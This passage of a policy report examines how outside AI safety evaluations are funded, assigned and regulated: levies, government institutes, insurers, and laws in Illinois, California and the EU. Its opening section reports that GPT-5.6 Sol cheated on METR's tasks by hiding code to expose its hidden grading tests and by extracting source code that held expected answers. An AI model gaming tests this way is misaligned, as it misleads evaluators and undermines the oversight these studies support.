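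### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with better access, the right way to score a test can be unclear. METR used a set of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the model's private reasoning and a version of the model called "railfree".

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

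METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest estimate, which follows METR's standard rule, puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That estimate may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The highest estimate gives the model credit for finding faults in the test, an ability that may not help it with real work but that someone worried about computer security might consider important.

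Leaving out the cheating attempts removes several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The upper end of the range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

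METR got the lowest figure by following its usual rule, so it hadn't chosen that figure to suit this result. It also published all three figures, which showed readers that a scoring decision could change the estimate more than twentyfold. The amount of cheating may depend on the instructions, so another tester could get different figures from the same model. An outsider who saw only the finished programs would probably miss more of the cheating, count some of it as success, and not know that her estimate was too high.

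## Separating who pays from who evaluates

Testers who need deep access to a model, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, usually have to accept the developer's terms, and commercial testers usually need its money as well. Under some proposals, developers would still have to pay for testing but could no longer choose the evaluator.

### One assessment under four arrangements

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the WardNotes example, is about to release a new model. An outside evaluator finds that the model refuses to give help with pathogens at first but provides it later in long conversations. The table shows who could influence that finding under four ways of organising the assessment.

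| | Developer hires | Levy and fund | Government tests | Insurer or buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Alder | The fund | The government, which uses its own staff or contractors | The insurer or buyer |
| Who pays | Alder | All developers, through the levy | Taxpayers | The insurer or buyer |
| Who sets the scope | Alder, in the contract | The evaluator, whose plan an oversight body checks | The institute, as far as its access allows | The insurer or buyer |
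| Who holds the report | Alder, under most contracts | Alder and the oversight body | The government | The insurer or buyer |
| Who can dismiss the evaluator | Alder | The fund | Ministers, though Alder can refuse early access | The insurer or buyer |

If Alder hires the evaluator, Alder can exclude long conversations from the contract, or give the next contract to a firm that missed the flaw. Funding the evaluator through a levy prevents both, unless developers gain control of the fund or the fund has only one qualified evaluator to send. A government institute can report the flaw without losing a client, but it may need Alder's permission to test the model before release, and a minister who wants Alder to invest in the country may not welcome the finding. An insurer has good reason to look for the flaw only if its policy covers the damage.

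### How a levy would work

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deep audit costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several. But because the fund is voluntary, the largest contributors can threaten to leave, which gives them some of the influence that the fund is supposed to remove.

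Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, is funded through an irrevocable trust. Meta initially put $130 million into the trust, which also holds the board members' contracts, so Meta can't simply fire members who criticize it. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

They instead want a compulsory levy to pay for independent verification organisations (IVOs), their term for licensed outside evaluators. One public or nonprofit body would license and oversee the IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the levy, assign the assessments and pay for them.

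Developers would pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how many families of models they have, how often they change them and how complex the assessments are. A publicly accountable authority would approve the budget and the fees. Neither developers nor IVOs would have any role in governing the fund. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- ordinary assessments
- a protected reserve for repeating assessments, retesting repaired systems and responding to incidents
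- grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators
- public reports on the combined findings
- administration, security, appeals and audits of the fund itself

The separate reserve matters because neither the original evaluator nor the developers could veto its use. If Alder's first evaluator reported that the safeguards worked and an incident later suggested otherwise, the fund could pay someone else to check.

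To win an assessment, an IVO would submit a plan that specifies the version of the system, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bidders without adequate expertise or security, and only then compare prices. If several bidders qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or choose by competition. Alder could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not choose the replacement.

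This gives the committee more discretion, and so more room for favouritism, than the random assignment in the Gujarat trial did. The fund could remove much of that discretion by drawing lots among the qualified bidders.

Alder might still withhold evidence, in which case an arbitration authority would make a binding decision on whether Alder had to hand it over. If the evidence didn't exist, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so Alder could not pass by keeping poor records.

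The fund would pay the evaluator in stages, as it collected its data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final report. The payment would not depend on whether the conclusions were good or bad for Alder, or on how many failures the evaluator found. In the incentive model described earlier, the evaluator would still care about f, its future profit, but that profit would come from the fund and Alder could not take it away.

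Alder and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Alder could dispute the findings or fix the problems, but unresolved issues would stay on record.

The oversight body would also review a random sample of assessments, plus high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could demand more testing at the IVO's expense or stop giving the IVO new work. These reviews resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but examining an evaluator's files may not reveal that a cleverer attack would have broken the safeguards. The reserve could pay for a second test, but only if specific evidence or risks justified one. If the fund also repeated a random fifth of all assessments in full, it would spend about 20 percent more on testing, and evaluators would not know in advance which assessments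 it would repeat.

Chowdhury and one of her co-authors work for an evaluation company. Their design would extend paid evaluation to many companies that only use AI, and it includes grants for new evaluators, so the two could benefit from it. This is a stronger reason to question how much evaluation they propose than to doubt their rules for assigning it.

### What the existing levies show

Kalkar and colleagues' main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires these companies to pay for it, and Congress later extended the requirement to broker-dealers. A company that doesn't pay faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's budget.

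The PCAOB shows that the United States can run a compulsory levy for many years without giving individual companies control of the money. But the levy pays only for supervising auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for collecting the money and checking evaluators' work, but not for assigning evaluators.

Drug approval more closely matches the proposal in how evaluators are assigned. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and a company that dislikes the reviewers can't hire others. However, the agency reviews results that the companies supply, while the proposed IVOs would also run their own tests. No existing scheme that Kalkar and colleagues describe combines a compulsory levy with assigned private evaluators, so Gujarat remains the best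 evidence for that combination.

### Government institutes

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. They reported roughly 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially less money and fewer people than the British institute.

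A government institute is well suited to tests that involve secret information. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some tests for biological or nuclear dangers require classified information, which most private evaluators can't see. They cite a study of nine other auditing regimes, in which public bodies or their appointees played a larger role where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. A government institute costs the public money, and outside expertise grows slowly if the institute does everything itself. It can avoid the second problem by hiring contractors or giving grants.

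Developers mostly grant early access voluntarily, so an institute that publishes a harsh report could lose early access to the next model, just as METR could. It would still have its budget and could test the public version, so the threat is smaller than it is for a small company that depends on one developer's fees.

The government may also prefer a particular result, because it wants its country's AI industry to succeed or wants to use the models in its own departments. Ministers can then move staff to other subjects or cut the budget without changing any reports. In December 2025, the international network of government AI safety institutes became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name shows how governments can redefine what such institutes are for, though it is no evidence that anyone changed a finding.

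Readers often can't check for such pressure because governments rarely publish much about their tests. Brundage and colleagues consider the British institute an exception, though its publications are still limited. If a government found Alder's flaw, it might have a good security reason to keep quiet, but outsiders could not tell whether the real reason was political.

Two federal proposals would give CAISI a different role. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have it license private evaluators, and the FRONTIER AI Act would ask it to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Unless Congress also gave CAISI more staff, this work could leave it less time to test models.

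### Insurers and buyers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices, among other things. Koivula and Tlaie offer this as a model for AI.

Brundage and colleagues also think insurers are worth considering as payers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from this arrangement. However, the paper doesn't recommend any one way of paying and says there is little evidence on the alternatives.

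An insurer has a financial interest in accurate assessment only for losses up to its policy limit. Suppose Alder's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the policy pays at most $50 million, and an assessment that costs $1 million would halve the chance of disaster. The assessment would reduce the expected damage by $5 million a year but save the insurer only $25,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI's potential for widespread harm makes insurance difficult, and they want stronger liability laws. Insurers could also refuse to cover AI at all, and Brundage and colleagues report that some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks.

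Buyers bear the full consequences of a bad product, but each has little reason to pay for a test that helps all the others. If 100 hospitals split a $1 million assessment equally, each would pay $10,000, but each would be better off if the other 99 paid for it. Buyers might also want a generous result, as some investors did with credit ratings.

They may not get the evidence either. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and reliable data in time, which hampered later audits. A hospital that wanted to examine Alder's safeguards would have the same problem unless a contract or law required Alder to cooperate.

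### What the laws require

Illinois and California have passed the most important American laws on outside evaluation, and both let the developer choose the evaluator. The table below draws on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the American measures and Brundage and colleagues' summary of the European code. A dash means that the relevant summary gives no rule on that point.

| Law or proposal | Is an assessment compulsory? | Who pays? | What counts as independent? |
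|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on the result |
| California SB 813 | No | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | No operational or management dependence, and freedom from the company's control |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No fund for audits; auditors pay to register | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity |
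| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, it is a pilot | — | — |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, if they can find a qualified evaluator | — | — |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months for very large developers | — | A licence from the Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | It outlines audits twice a year | — | A licence from CAISI |

Of the three states with major laws on frontier AI, only Illinois requires audits; California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before final passage, covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

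The audit checks whether a developer has met the act's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. If Alder's framework didn't require tests of long conversations, Alder could pass its audit even though its model gave dangerous help in them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and might notice the missing tests then, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe.

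Its test of independence has gaps too. The text forbids a "financial interest in the other party" without defining the phrase. If it covers only ownership, Accenture, which Anthropic pays and does other business with, might qualify to audit Anthropic. Alder could also rehire the same auditor every year, since the text has no rotation rule. The text also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

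Alder would have to publish a summary of the audit and a copy of the report within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets and material bearing on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allowed. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Large developers must also pay Illinois a levy in proportion to the cost of administering the act, but the money goes to the state's administration and not to auditors.

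California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an evaluator can become a designated independent verification organization (IVO). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated IVO must report each year any funding changes that affect its independence, and the agency must consider in its rules whether to suspend an IVO whose conflicts impair its judgement.

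A developer might volunteer for an audit because it can help in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. An audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have led courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

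Connecticut's pilot uses a similar incentive. The state can approve up to five IVOs, and companies that pass an IVO's checks can use the result as evidence in civil cases.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029, auditors must register before selling the AI audits the law covers, and the public will be able to report misconduct. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. If the law had applied to METR's review, that rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing an employer they had left within the previous 12 months. The final digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains neither rule, only a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

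The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it has some force because a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, so the shortage of evaluators weakens the code as well as the market.

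Ohio has considered a voluntary licence that would require independence from the whole AI industry, not just from the client being audited. It would exclude a firm that audited one AI developer while advising another. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be useful.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

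The accord adds an outside auditor but doesn't make the auditor financially independent of the company. Kalkar and colleagues fear that official approval of this arrangement will devalue independent verification. Their account of American policy, which runs to October 2026, describes the accord as voluntary and mentions no change to it. Although a company that leaves the accord risks only embarrassment, the accord could still do some good by getting companies used to outside auditors before Illinois requires them in 2028.

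### Objections to a levy

For the largest developers, cost is a weak objection. A $1 million audit would cost a company at Illinois's revenue threshold 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. Koivula and Tlaie say their proposed contributions are similar to what large American companies already pay for financial audits. Kalkar and colleagues eventually want to include smaller companies that use AI, for which the burden would be heavier. A sliding scale and an exemption for low-risk uses would help. Kalkar and colleagues also expect developers to bear the cost, but developers could pass some of it on to their customers through higher prices.

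The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety tests of the leading models. If only two teams could test for dangerous biology, each would assess Alder every second time even under strict rotation, and their staff could still hope for a job there. A levy can pay for training, and small evaluators could combine their skills in one bid. Neither would quickly add experienced testers, so a law that required too many assessments too soon would probably lead to hasty ones.

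A fund also gives developers a new target for lobbying. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to clarify auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, addressing concerns from Anthropic and others. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Their expertise is useful, and competitors may keep one another honest, but all the companies would gain from easier tests. Kalkar and colleagues would let developers give technical advice on a call for bids but not vote on who wins.

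People with strong views about AI risk could capture the fund, just as developers could. A single committee that thought extinction was the only risk worth testing for, or that dismissed that risk entirely, could steer most of the country's paid evaluation in one direction. At present, an evaluator that one donor rejects can approach another. Fixed terms and published decisions would limit the danger, but letting donors, universities and individuals keep paying for tests outside the fund would be better protection.

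Finally, critics say nobody can license evaluators until there are standards for evaluating them. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but Kalkar and colleagues agree that the standards and the institutions to apply them don't exist yet. They would first check what an official can already verify, such as an evaluator's expertise, records and conflicts of interest, then require methods as researchers validate them.

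Waiting for complete standards would also leave developers hiring their own evaluators, as they do now, without agreed standards. But even with good standards, a fund could be too slow to be useful. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' count. If the fund spent two weeks collecting bids, two weeks hearing Alder's objections and six weeks testing, it would publish its report after the next model had come out. It could save the first four weeks by assigning Alder a different evaluator each year, before anyone knew what the next model could do.
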